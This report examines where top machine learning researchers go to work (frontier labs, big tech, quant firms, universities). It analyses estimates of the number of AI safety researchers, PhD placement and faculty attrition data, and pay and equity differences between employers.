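# Where top machine learning talent goes and what that means for safety research capacity

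## How many people are involved, and how they are counted

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, and nearly every current AI system depends on it. People with advanced training in the subject mostly go to four kinds of employer. Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. Big tech companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, mostly have their machine learning staff work on products. Quant firms are trading firms and hedge funds that hire researchers to build the mathematical models they trade with. Universities keep some as professors, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students.

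A small number of machine learning researchers become safety researchers, who work mainly on reducing the risks of advanced AI. Some do technical work, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour, and others research governance and policy. They work at frontier labs, universities, nonprofits and a few government institutes, so a safety career can include several of the same employers as any other machine learning career. The fullest public estimate, from September 2025, is about 600 people worldwide on the technical side and 500 on the non-technical side. This estimate is less certain than it looks, as is any estimate of the talent pool that safety researchers come from.

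### Who counts as "top" talent

There is no agreed definition of top machine learning talent. People who study it use what they can count, in practice degrees, conference papers or jobs.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025) counts AI-relevant degrees, from bachelor's degrees to new PhDs, and sorts them into "AI software" and "AI hardware". Counts of research talent usually use a new PhD as the cut-off. This is a large advantage for tracing careers because people finish the degree before they choose an employer, so a graduate who joins a quant firm is counted the same way as one who joins OpenAI. But a PhD is a poor guide to ability, and the cut-off excludes many people who end up in safety. Ryan Kidd co-directs MATS, a large mentorship programme for new safety researchers. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (2026), an interview on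 The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he said that about 15% of MATS fellows already have a PhD and 20% don't yet have a bachelor's degree.

Publishing a paper at a leading conference is a stricter test. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) defines elite talent as researchers with a paper at NeurIPS. The conference accepted 5,823 papers in 2025, with 25,677 authors between them, and Ma and Yang sampled more than 10,000 of those authors. The 2019 dataset that Carnegie Endowment (2025) reused to follow Chinese researchers had only 675 people in it, from a year when the conference accepted about a fifth of submissions. Ma and Yang compare NeurIPS authors to Navy Seals, which is too flattering for someone listed seventh on a paper. A larger problem is that the measure misses researchers whose employers keep results secret, including nearly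 everyone at quant firms and many people at frontier labs.

Job counts include people who don't publish. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a classifier to identify jobs in which people design, train, fine-tune, scale or deploy AI systems. It estimates that the United States had about 519,000 such workers in March 2026, under 1% of national employment. Earlier counts were higher because they also included workers who only use AI tools or whose tasks AI might change. Since 519,000 is far too many people to call "top" talent, a narrower measure is employment at a frontier lab. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together employ more than 11,000 people, according to Mentat's news digest *Safety's rounding error*, but that figure includes all staff, even recruiters and salespeople.

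Which country has the most top talent depends on the measure. In 2025, 41% of NeurIPS authors worked in China and 34% in the United States, compared with 27% and 46% in 2022. Grouping the 2025 authors by where they took their first degree raises China's share to 57% and lowers the American share to 13%. Counting staff at the four labs above would instead put most of the talent in the United States and Britain. The relative size of the safety field also depends on the comparison. Six hundred technical safety researchers amount to one for every 43 authors at a single NeurIPS, one for every 18 employees of the four labs, or one for every 865 American AI developers.

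### Who counts as a safety researcher

Safety research overlaps with ordinary machine learning research, so any boundary between them is partly a matter of judgment. Stephen McAleese, who made the 2025 estimate, drew a fairly strict one in an earlier post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022). The post defines AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. It excludes self-driving car safety and bias in present systems. It counts scientists, engineers and analysts as researchers and measures them in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each work 20 hours a week count as one. Technical research includes conceptual work as well as experiments, and non-technical research includes governance, policy and studies of the field itself.

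By 2025 the non-technical category had broadened. McAleese's newer list includes the campaign group Pause AI, a support service for whistleblowers and 50 people at the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees AI rules. About 80 of the roughly 490 people in the published table belong to organisations labelled "advocacy", so the number of governance researchers is well below 500.

Counting authors instead of staff gives a much larger total. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) filtered conference papers by 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, used a language model to check the matches, and found 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. Nearly half of those papers matched only ethics keywords, and anyone with a single matching paper was counted, regardless of what else they worked on that year.

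The number of safety papers has also grown much faster than the number of safety researchers. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that the conferences it covers accepted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, a rise from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. The count doubled every year on average, and no estimate of full-time staff shows growth close to that. Some of the gap must come from mainstream researchers who occasionally write a safety paper, and some may come from new labels on old topics. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026), which covers authorship in computer science, cites career studies that separate a core of researchers who publish continuously from a large transient group. FTE counts are meant to measure something like that core.

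### The 2025 estimate and its critics

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) updates the earlier post with a longer list of organisations. The last column below is calculated from the two rounded totals.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Implied growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Non-technical FTEs | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

McAleese found 70 technical organisations (67 of them still active) and 49 non-technical ones, estimated the number of staff at each, and added up the estimates. The estimates drew on team pages, LinkedIn and published output, and McAleese told a commenter that the last step in estimating was "an intuitive guess". For the large labs, where no team page lists the safety staff, McAleese used research agendas and papers, and counted only teams that work full-time on technical safety or on interpretability,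 the study of what goes on inside a model. This gave 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

Commenters thought the lab figures were too low, and one put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. McAleese accepted that the labs had been growing quickly and that the figures leave out staff who work on safety only some of the time, of whom there could be many. Individual entries are also uncertain. The count for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley fell from 25 to 10 between the two posts, which looks more like a revised estimate than an actual loss of staff.

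One reader compared the two posts year by year and argued that the 2025 count was too low. McAleese's 2022 post put the technical field of 2016 at under 50 people, while the 2025 post put it at over 100. The reader reasoned that if each new count finds people whom the last one missed, the latest is presumably missing people too, and roughly estimated that the true 2025 total was 50–100% higher than the count, or 900 to 1,200. McAleese agreed that the newer list was longer but pointed to another cause, a change in how the model estimates past years. The newer model gives every organisation its 2025 staff from the day of its founding. Five groups on the list date from 2016, so the model adds 52 people in that year, most of whom can't have been there. This weakens the reader's argument considerably. The labs and the missing organisations are better evidence of an undercount than the revisions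 are.

The non-technical estimate may instead be too high. A commenter on the 2022 post suggested cutting its estimate to about 55, partly because CSET, where it counted 10 people, isn't focused on AI safety. The 2025 list counts 20 people at CSET and 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, up from 4. A good part of the fivefold growth therefore comes from counting more broadly, but probably not all of it. Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance" rose from 45 to over 300 in the same period, though scholars choose their own tags.

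### How fast the technical field is growing

Doubling in three years means growth of 26% a year. The exponential curve that McAleese fitted to the years 2010–2025 gives 21%, and the curve in the 2022 post gave 28%. The two models treat past staffing differently, so the lower figure is not evidence of a slowdown. The 2022 model assumed that each organisation grew steadily from nothing to its current size, which makes the early headcounts small and the curve steep. The 2025 model assumes constant staffing, which makes the early headcounts too big and the curve too flat. So 21% is probably an underestimate of past growth.

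The 26% growth rate also has problems. The longer list in 2025 inflates it, although rounding lowers it, since the unrounded totals of 277 and 604 give 30%. A bigger problem is that McAleese gave a range of 99 to 558 for the 2022 figure, so growth to 604 could be anywhere from 3% to 83% a year. Kidd (2025) says in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the number of researchers in the field is growing 1.25-fold a year. That is close to 26%, but it may not be independent evidence, because McAleese thanks Kidd for sharing data on organisations.

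It is clearer that many of the new people joined new organisations. Those founded in 2023 or later, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the model-testing nonprofit METR, account for about 240 of the 604. The older organisations have grown by less than a third in three years. One commenter guessed that research on making AI more capable was growing by 30–40% a year, which would make safety researchers a shrinking share of the whole, but that guess is at least as rough as the counts of safety researchers.

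### Partial counts from 2026

Nobody appears to have published a comparable count of the whole field for 2026. The closest count covers only the labs. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggested that the people who focus on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. According to Mentat, the remark was based on a count of about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their workforce, with around 200 of them at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

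McAleese had only 85 technical people at the first three of those companies. Different definitions probably explain at least part of the gap, which is too large to be explained by six months of hiring. Olson's column doesn't disclose a method, and "safety" at a company may include policy staff and the moderators who deal with abusive users. If all 373 were technical safety researchers, using that figure instead would raise the 2025 total from about 600 to about 890, which is best taken as an upper limit on the correction for those four companies.

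Counts of lab staff also go out of date fastest. In January 2026 Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team, which works on making models pursue the goals their developers intend, was tripling in size each year, and that the nonprofit FAR.AI was doubling. If the field grew for a year at its past rate, the technical total would be near 750 by McAleese's method, and a true figure above 1,000 would not be very surprising.

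### Stock and flow

All of these totals are stocks, meaning the number of people in the field at one moment. Over any period, a stock changes by the flow of people into the field minus the flow out.

> Researchers next year = researchers this year − leavers + entrants
>
> Entrants = people in the pool × share who apply × share accepted × share who stay, added up over all pools

*Researchers* are safety researchers, counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs), with separate accounts for technical and governance staff. *Leavers* are people who stop having safety as their main work during the year, whether they move to a product team, join a quant firm or retire. Changing employers within safety doesn't count. Three technical groups on McAleese's list, with 25 people in total, closed in 2024, but those people should not all be counted as leavers. One of the groups, the Machine Intelligence Research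 Institute, turned from technical research to advocacy and reappears on the non-technical list with five people, so anyone who stayed through the change moved from one account to the other.

*Entrants* are people who take up safety research as their main work and were not doing it the year before. A *pool* is a group they might come from, such as new PhDs, big tech engineers or quant researchers. The *share who apply* is the fraction of a pool that applies during the year for a safety job, a training fellowship or a doctoral place with a safety group. The *share accepted* is the fraction of those applicants who get an offer and take it. The *share who stay* is the fraction of those accepted who go on to a lasting safety job. Anyone who leaves after starting that job is counted only as a leaver, so that no departure is counted twice. The three shares multiplied together give the *conversion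 rate*, the fraction of a pool that becomes working safety researchers.

The equations are true by definition, so the only difficulty is measuring the quantities in them. McAleese's two technical totals show a net gain of about 100 people a year. The number who entered is that gain plus the number who left, which can't be worked out from the totals alone. Even an acceptance rate depends on who counts as an applicant. By Kidd's figures, the summer 2025 MATS programme accepted 4.3% of everyone who began an application but about 7% of those who finished every stage.

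The shares of applicants accepted are also not independent of each other. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, and that share has since fallen even though the programme grew, because applications grew faster. Where the number of places is fixed, doubling the number of applicants halves the share accepted but leaves the number of entrants the same, though the entrants may be better.

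## Where new AI PhDs work, and who later leaves universities

New PhDs in North America are the best documented of the groups that safety researchers might come from. The Computing Research Association, which represents university computing departments, has run the Taulbee Survey every year since 1974. Departments that respond report where their new PhDs went to work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics, uses these responses to count the new AI and machine learning PhDs who took a first job in the United States or Canada.

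### First jobs after the PhD

Of these graduates, 288 went to industry in 2024, 145 to academia and 9 to government. They finished their degrees between July 2023 and June 2024, before the very large pay offers that made news in 2025. The table's government row and shares are calculated from Stanford HAI's counts.

| First job | 2010 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Change, 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
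| Industry | 76 | 280 | 278 | 288 | +8 |
| Academia | 72 | 79 | 103 | 145 | +66 |
| Government | 6 | 3 | 7 | 9 | +6 |
| Total | 154 | 362 | 388 | 442 | +80 |
| Industry's share | 49% | 77% | 72% | 65% | −12 points |

The yearly number of new AI PhDs rose by 80 between 2022 and 2024, and 66 of the extra graduates went into academia. Stanford HAI rounds this up to "all of the growth". It also says in its summary that industry's share stayed flat, but by its own counts the share fell, because the number of graduates going to industry barely changed while the total grew. Between 2010 and 2022, by contrast, the yearly total rose by 208, and 204 of the extra graduates went to industry.

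The same chapter gives two figures for industry's share in 2024, 65% in the text and 62.75% in a chart. Both count the same 288 people who went to industry, but the first divides by the 442 who went to industry, academia or government, while the second divides by 459, adding 17 who were self-employed, unemployed or doing something else. *Taulbee Survey 2024* (Siek and Batten, 2025) gives the full breakdown. The 77% for 2022 is a share of the three sectors, so the right comparison is with 65%. Comparing it with 62.75% would overstate the fall by more than two percentage points.

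Of the 288 people who took industry jobs, 213 went into research posts and 59 into non-research posts, while the rest took industry postdocs or jobs of unknown type. Among graduates with known outcomes, 63% of those in AI went to industry, compared with about 53% of those in all other computing specialties.

### What the figures leave out

The survey groups all industry jobs together, so its data don't show how many graduates start at quant firms or frontier labs.

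Records of later job moves confirm that finance is a significant employer. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used about 535 million employment records to trace people who left an AI job at one firm for a job at another. Seven of the ten most central firms in the 2022 American network were technology companies, but the bank JPMorgan Chase was also in the top ten. JPMorgan is not a quant firm, though, and the study leaves out first jobs. Hiring also became more concentrated, with the top tenth of firms across the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia hiring 73% of the workers who made such moves in 2022, up from 56% in 2010.

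Half of departments answered the Taulbee Survey in 2024, down from 61% in 2022. Those departments awarded 2,352 computing PhDs, but didn't report jobs for 641 of the graduates or specialties for 545. Some people with machine learning skills are counted under other specialties, since robotics and computer vision have their own category. Including that category would change industry's share in 2024 by less than one percentage point, so this classification problem matters less than the missing departments.

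The 442 graduates are therefore a count of known cases, not an estimate of the whole pool. US universities awarded about 6,000 PhDs in "AI software" fields in 2024, according to degree statistics that Stanford HAI also reports. That is more than ten times the 545 AI and machine learning PhDs that Siek and Batten list, including those with unknown jobs. Missing departments can explain only a small part of this gap. Most of it must arise because the degree statistics cover a much broader set of fields, including applied mathematics and general programming.

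Changes in which departments answer can also create false trends. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* warns that larger and more research-intensive departments may respond more consistently, and it now bases most trends on departments that answered every year. Its response rate recovered to 62% in 2025 only because it invited fewer departments; the number that answered fell from 157 to 141.

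The largest omission is people without a PhD. In 2024 US universities awarded about 121,000 bachelor's degrees and 95,000 master's degrees in AI software fields. These graduates are important to safety research because most MATS fellows don't have a PhD. The Taulbee tables for bachelor's and master's programmes cover degrees and enrolment but not jobs. As indirect evidence, Stanford HAI reports that employment among the youngest software developers has fallen since 2024 while overall AI hiring has grown. New graduates with ordinary programming skills therefore seem to face a harder market than AI specialists, although the figures don't show where either group works.

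None of these sources records whether a graduate works on safety. They can be used to estimate roughly how many people are in one pool of potential safety researchers, but not what share of them go into safety work.

### Fewer students are starting computing degrees

New enrolment in computer science has started to fall. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* compared the same departments in both years and found that new enrolment in 2025–26 was 12.9% lower than a year earlier at bachelor's level, 10.3% lower at master's level and 15.0% lower at doctoral level. Stanford HAI reports a similar fall of 11% in the number of undergraduates majoring in computer science at four-year universities.

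The undergraduate figures depend on which degrees and departments are counted. New bachelor's enrolment rose by 1.2% when the Computing Research Association included computer engineering and information degrees and used a wider group of departments. Some students may be choosing a related subject instead of leaving computing. Doctoral intake fell on this broader measure too, from 3,419 to 2,982.

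Stanford HAI links the undergraduate decline to a weaker market for entry-level programmers, as AI automates more coding tasks. This is plausible for undergraduates but not for PhDs, because applications to doctoral programmes have risen sharply. The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* shows international applications increasing from 15,469 in 2022 to 29,071 in 2025, and domestic ones from 4,444 to 6,419. One person can apply to many departments, so the number of applicants may have grown more slowly. Still, a smaller intake seems more likely to result from funding, visas or the number of places than from a lack of interest.

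In 2025, the departments that report every year awarded a record 1,351 computer science doctorates, 16% more than the year before, because the large intakes of the early 2020s were graduating. The Computing Research Association expects the smaller intake of 2025 to reduce the number of new PhDs in the early 2030s. Until then, falling enrolment is unlikely to limit how many people with doctorates could move into safety research. Master's graduates will become scarcer sooner, because their courses are much shorter and total master's enrolment in computer science has already fallen by about 26%.

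### The "brain drain" and the rise in academic jobs

People often call the movement of AI researchers from universities to companies a "brain drain". *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), a study of scientific norms in AI, uses the term and repeats an older estimate that 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into industry. Stanford HAI's counts match that figure for 2020 but are higher for 2022 and lower for 2024.

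In interviews for Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), professors and department chairs at four American universities disagreed about whether academia faces a brain drain. Some argued that companies were emptying the departments that train the next PhD students, with no public benefit. Others saw universities as a thriving part of a booming labour market. Stanford HAI argues that the near-doubling of academic jobs since 2022 challenges the brain drain idea.

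That argument depends on what the new jobs are. A postdoc is a temporary research post that people often take between a PhD and a professorship, while a tenure-track post can lead to a permanent one. Siek and Batten report that of the 145 AI graduates who entered academia in 2024, 62 took postdocs and only 38 took tenure-track posts. Another 21 became researchers, 15 took teaching jobs and 9 joined other kinds of computing department. Postdocs can't account for the whole increase since 2022, because 66 more graduates entered academia in 2024 than in 2022, and only 62 took postdocs in 2024. If the mix of jobs had been the same in both years, about 28 of the extra 66 would be postdocs.

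Better evidence on the change comes from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients*, a table from a federal survey of people finishing doctorates. The survey covers all US universities, and more than 90% of doctoral graduates answer it, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025). The table records plans at graduation for computing as a whole, so AI graduates are only part of the total. The numbers below are calculated from the center's published percentages for 2022 and 2024 and rounded to the nearest ten.

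| Plans of new US computing doctors | 2022 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postdoc | 320 | 440 | +120 |
| Tenure-track job | 170 | 240 | +70 |
| Other academic job | 90 | 150 | +60 |
| Job in industry or business | 880 | 800 | −80 |
| Still looking for work or study | 370 | 500 | +130 |

About half of the academic growth came from postdocs, and a little under a third from tenure-track jobs. More people also finished their PhDs without a job, and fewer had one lined up at a company. This looks more like weak hiring by companies than new enthusiasm for university careers. Hiring was probably less weak for AI specialists, whose numbers in industry held steady, but some of them may also have taken postdocs while waiting for the market to improve. The number of postdocs rose outside computing too. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Postdoctoral Appointments Rise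 While Graduate Enrollment Slows* (2026) counts 69,877 postdocs across science, engineering and health in 2024, a record and 6.1% more than in 2023.

The increase in academia's share had largely reversed by 2025. Among all new computing PhDs at the same departments, industry's share fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association. Academia's share fell from 40.1% in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025. The association's redesigned 2025 tables no longer list employment by specialty, so there is no matching figure for AI, but AI is unlikely to have moved strongly in the opposite direction. Stanford HAI's claim that the growth in academic jobs reverses a decade-long trend therefore looks premature.

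Universities still value postdoc experience when hiring. The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* reports that 38% of the new assistant professors hired in 2025 came from a recent postdoc and only 17% came straight from a PhD. The postdocs of 2024 could therefore become supervisors in the late 2020s, or they could leave for companies first. First-job figures don't show which will happen, and they don't cover existing professors.

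### How many professors leave for companies

Few computing professors leave academia each year. In 2025, 109 departments reported losing 267 members of staff, of whom 105 retired and 101 moved to an academic post elsewhere. Only 20 (7.5%) took a non-academic job. The departments in the survey had about 3,570 tenured and tenure-track professors, so fewer than 6 in 1,000 left for a job outside academia. Johnson and Schneider (2026) found that, across all subjects, tenure-track faculty have lower voluntary turnover than any other group of university employees they compared.

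Computing departments hired 55 people from industry in 2025, more than they lost to it, but mostly as teachers and instructors or in other posts off the tenure track. These hires don't simply make up for the departures, because someone who leaves a company to teach programming doesn't replace a professor who ran a machine learning group.

The count of 20 could be too low. A professor who works at a company while on leave may still be listed in the department. Another 36 losses involved a switch to part-time work or a reason that was unknown or "other". But even if all 36 had gone to companies, the departure rate would be only about 1.6% a year.

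A more serious problem is that the survey doesn't separate AI from the rest of computing. AI professors could leave at several times the average rate without changing the overall figure much, and even a few departures could matter a lot if those who left were unusually good supervisors. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2024) document what they call an "unprecedented brain drain" of AI professors between 2004 and 2018. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the migration of AI researchers "well-documented", citing a 2025 study by Jurowetzki and co-authors. Both descriptions are compatible with a low departure rate for computing as a whole.

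Universities may lose more people at the hiring stage than through departures. Departments tried to hire 388 assistant professors in 2025 and filled 303 posts. Refused offers were the main reason in 45 of 98 answers about why a post of any rank stayed empty, and the lack of a suitable candidate was the main reason in 21. The Computing Research Association doesn't report where the people who refused offers went. Some must have chosen other universities, and those refusals would leave academia no worse off overall.

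The number of tenure-track faculty fell at every rank in 2025, for the first time since at least 2020. Assistant professors were down 6.6% and full professors 5.4%. Retirements outnumbered departures to non-academic jobs by five to one, so hiring by companies can't be the main direct cause. Departments expect to have 11.5% more assistant professors a year later, but they will have to persuade more candidates to accept offers.

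### What a department loses when a professor leaves

A professor's departure affects teaching first. A colleague who may know the subject less well takes over the professor's advanced courses, or the department stops offering them. Current PhD students need a new supervisor unless the professor can keep supervising them remotely. The professor also takes no students in the next admissions round, so several years later the department produces fewer specialists. That leaves fewer candidates for the postdocs and professorships that would train the following cohort.

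Gofman and Jin provide some evidence for the teaching part of this chain. They found that after universities lost AI professors, students from those universities founded fewer AI startups and raised less money. The effect was significant for losses of tenured professors, deep learning professors and professors at top universities. Additional tests suggested that the results were unlikely to come from a shock, such as a local recession or a crisis at one university, that both drove away professors and discouraged founders. Gofman and Jin concluded that a loss of AI knowledge among the founders best explained their results.

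The timing of the effect supports this. Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain*, which describes an early version of the research, reports that the harm was greatest for students who enrolled after the professor had left. If the harm had come mainly from interrupted supervision or lost contacts, students already enrolled when the professor left should have suffered most. The effect was also larger for PhD students than for master's students or undergraduates.

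Another possible explanation is that ambitious students avoid a department once its best-known AI professor has left, and enrol elsewhere. The number of startups would then fall at the university that lost the professor and rise at the one that gained the students, with a much smaller loss overall. This would also make the effect stronger among later cohorts. It would be less worrying for the total supply of talent, though not for the department.

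The findings don't transfer directly to safety research either. Founding a company requires money and a market as well as technical knowledge, and the study covers departures only up to 2018, before companies began to build products on large language models. But students probably learn less about safety too when nobody in their department specialises in it. This would hurt safety more than most subjects, because many departments are likely to have at most one safety specialist.

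The loss of supervision is easier to estimate. The median doctoral programme awarded about 0.45 PhDs per tenure-track professor in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association, so a department that doesn't replace a departing professor awards four or five fewer PhDs over a decade. If none of the 20 people who took non-academic jobs were replaced, the surveyed departments would award about 9 fewer PhDs a year, out of more than 2,000. Popular AI professors may supervise far more students than the median, and the losses would accumulate if another 20 left every year, but most departments eventually fill their vacancies. Recent departures alone therefore can't have reduced the number of computing PhDs very much.

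How a professor's departure from a university affects safety research capacity depends on what they do next. A safety researcher who moves to a frontier lab to do the same work stays in the field and may get more done there. But labs don't award PhDs, so fewer people may enter the field in later years unless the professor trains them in some other way. A machine learning professor who never worked on safety may add to the field by joining a lab's safety team. All of these cases look the same in surveys that record only "non-academic position".

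### Computing power as a reason to leave

Researchers who want to study the most capable models have a reason besides pay to leave universities, which can't afford to train those models. The US government budgeted $1.5 billion for non-defence academic AI research in 2021, about as much as Google spent on DeepMind alone, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. By 2024, companies produced 90% of notable AI models.

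These figures show the difference in resources, but not how many people left because of it. Google's spending on DeepMind also covered salaries, so it isn't a measure of computing power. A professor who moves to a frontier lab usually gets higher pay as well as more computing power, so the two motives are hard to separate. The shortage of computing power at universities should affect some researchers much more than others. Someone who studies how training at very large scale changes a model's behaviour can do little of that work at a university. A theorist, or someone who studies the internals of smaller models with public weights, has much less reason to move.

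The move can also change what people study. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority* reports that corporate safety research concentrates on work done before a model's release, including alignment, testing and evaluation, and gives less attention to problems that appear after release, such as bias. *Towards Industrial Convergence* cites several studies that found AI research in general has similarly narrowed towards a limited number of tasks and methods. A professor who works on alignment can probably continue that work at a frontier lab, with better access to models, but one who studies the effects of deployed systems may have to give up either the subject or the lab's computing power.

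## How pay differs between employers

Frontier labs usually offer more computing power and higher pay than universities, nonprofits and government institutes. The compensation gap is the difference in total yearly pay, including bonus and equity, between two jobs open to the same person. It is hard to measure from outside because employers advertise salaries, while companies pay much of the rest in shares. In the third quarter of 2026, equity made up almost two-thirds of what Anthropic spent on its staff.

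### What a pay package contains

Salary is the fixed part of a pay package. A bonus is extra cash that may depend on how well the employee or the firm has done, and quant firms pay a large part of their researchers' income as bonuses. Companies also pay one-off bonuses to attract people (a signing bonus) or to keep them until an agreed date (a retention bonus).

Equity is part-ownership of the company. Some employers give staff shares, and others give them options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price agreed now. Options are riskier because they are worth nothing if the share price is below the agreed price when the holder has to use them.

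Most equity vests over several years, meaning the employee comes to own it in stages. A common schedule lasts four years and gives nothing to anyone who leaves in the first year. Someone who leaves after two years forfeits half, so a rival may have to make up the loss to hire them.

Vested shares are only useful as income if somebody will buy them. Staff at a listed company can sell on the stock exchange for most of the year, though they often have to wait some months after the company first lists. Staff at a private company mostly depend on tender offers, in which investors or the company agree to buy a limited amount of stock from employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) described plans for one in February. Anthropic's shares had no public market until it listed in November, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration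 Statement* (2026).

Anthropic's listing required it to disclose its staff costs. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that they totaled $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per employee per month, which is about $1.28 million a year. Equity accounted for $1.07 billion of that, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026). The remaining $630 million works out to roughly $475,000 a year for each of about 5,300 employees. Average cash pay is lower, because the total includes benefits and the payroll taxes that the company owes, as *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026) explains.

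These averages cover everyone from recruiters to executives, so they aren't estimates of a researcher's pay. The equity expense also differs from what employees gain. Companies normally value a share grant on the day they make it and record that amount as an expense over the vesting period. An early employee whose shares have since risen tenfold may therefore be very rich, even though the company recorded a fairly small expense.

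### Comparing cash with equity

In an invented example, a researcher has two job offers. One is $500,000 a year in cash. The other is a $300,000 salary plus $1 million of equity that vests evenly over four years, which is worth $250,000 a year at the grant price.

| Yearly value | Cash offer | Equity offer |
|---|---|---|
| At the grant price | $500,000 | $550,000 |
| Shares fall 20% | $500,000 | $500,000 |
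| Shares fall 30% | $500,000 | $475,000 |
| Shares double | $500,000 | $800,000 |

The equity offer is worth more than the other offer at the grant price, but less if the share price falls 30%. The two offers are equal after a 20% fall, when the yearly equity is worth $200,000.

The table assumes that the share price changes soon after the grant and then stays the same. If the shares instead held their value for two years and then fell by 30%, the equity offer would pay $2.05 million over the four years, which is still more than the $2 million in cash. For a researcher who expects to leave within a year, the choice is between $500,000 and $300,000, because no shares would vest by then under the common schedule. Even a researcher who doesn't expect the price to fall has a good reason to value $250,000 of shares at less than $250,000 in cash, because employees may lose their savings and their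 jobs at the same time if the company does badly.

Anthropic's first week as a listed company shows how much the grant price can matter. It sold shares to investors at $83 each, and they closed at just over $97 on the first day of trading (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). US indexes were already at seven-month lows. The shares peaked at $115 (Inquisitr, 2026, *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off*). By the close on 24 November, they had fallen to $81.91 (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*).

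At that closing price, the invented equity offer would be worth about $547,000 a year if the employer had priced the grant at $83, $511,000 at $97, and $478,000 at the $115 peak. It would be worth less than the cash offer if the grant had been priced above about $102. Few employers would use a momentary peak, so the equity offer would probably still have been worth more than the cash offer that week. It would be less likely to stay ahead in a longer slump.

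Anthropic planned its February tender offer at a valuation of $350 billion, and by early November Kabir was writing about a possible listing at $1.5 trillion. People who had received equity at the start of the year therefore held shares worth several times their grant value, even after AI share prices fell in autumn 2026. The fall mattered most to people weighing new offers, because it made cash from a quant firm look better by comparison. It also slightly narrowed the gap between labs and nonprofits, which have no shares to give.

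### Advertised and typical pay

Job advertisements are the best public evidence on salaries because they describe real posts and some US states require them to include a pay range. Visa filings are also useful because a US employer that sponsors someone for an H-1B, the main work visa for graduates, must state the wage it will pay. But both sources usually leave out equity and most bonuses, so they understate pay at companies much more than at universities.

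In March 2026 Anthropic advertised a salary of $350,000–$500,000 plus equity for a role that required at least a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience (*Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, 2026). The advertisement doesn't break the range down by seniority, but the low end is presumably for people with less experience.

The table compares this with pay at other employers. The Anthropic figure is from 2026. The others are approximate figures for 2025, so they are better for judging the size of the gaps than for negotiating an offer. They come from advertisements and official pay scales, except those for Google and Meta, which are packages reported by employees.

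| Employer | Post | Yearly pay | Extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment researcher | $350,000–$500,000 | Equity |
| Leading quant firms | New researcher | $250,000–$300,000 | Bonus, often large |
| Google and Meta | New graduate to senior engineer | $200,000–$500,000 | Bonus and equity already included |
| Safety nonprofits | Technical researcher | Mostly $100,000–$250,000 | No equity |
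| US universities | Assistant professor of computing | $100,000–$150,000 for nine months | Summer pay from grants |
| US universities | Postdoc | From about $62,000 | Few |
| UK AI Security Institute | Junior to most senior technical staff | £65,000–£145,000 | Public-sector pension |
| US CAISI | Technical staff | Up to about $195,000 | Federal pension |

The UK AI Security Institute and the US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both need people who could work at the companies whose models they test. The British institute's highest salary is worth around $190,000, so someone who took that post over the lowest-paid one in Anthropic's range would give up about $160,000 a year, before counting any equity. Part of this gap is due to location, since rents, and salaries in most professions, are higher in San Francisco than in London. Location explains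 less of the gap for CAISI, which competes in the same national market as Anthropic.

Nonprofits have more freedom than governments over pay, and METR has advertised salaries above the range in the table, but they are limited by what donors will fund. A $10 million grant would cover 40 people for a year at $250,000 each, including overheads, but fewer than eight at Anthropic's average staff cost. Most nonprofits can't compete on pay for people who also have an offer from a lab, because matching the whole package would require them to shrink drastically.

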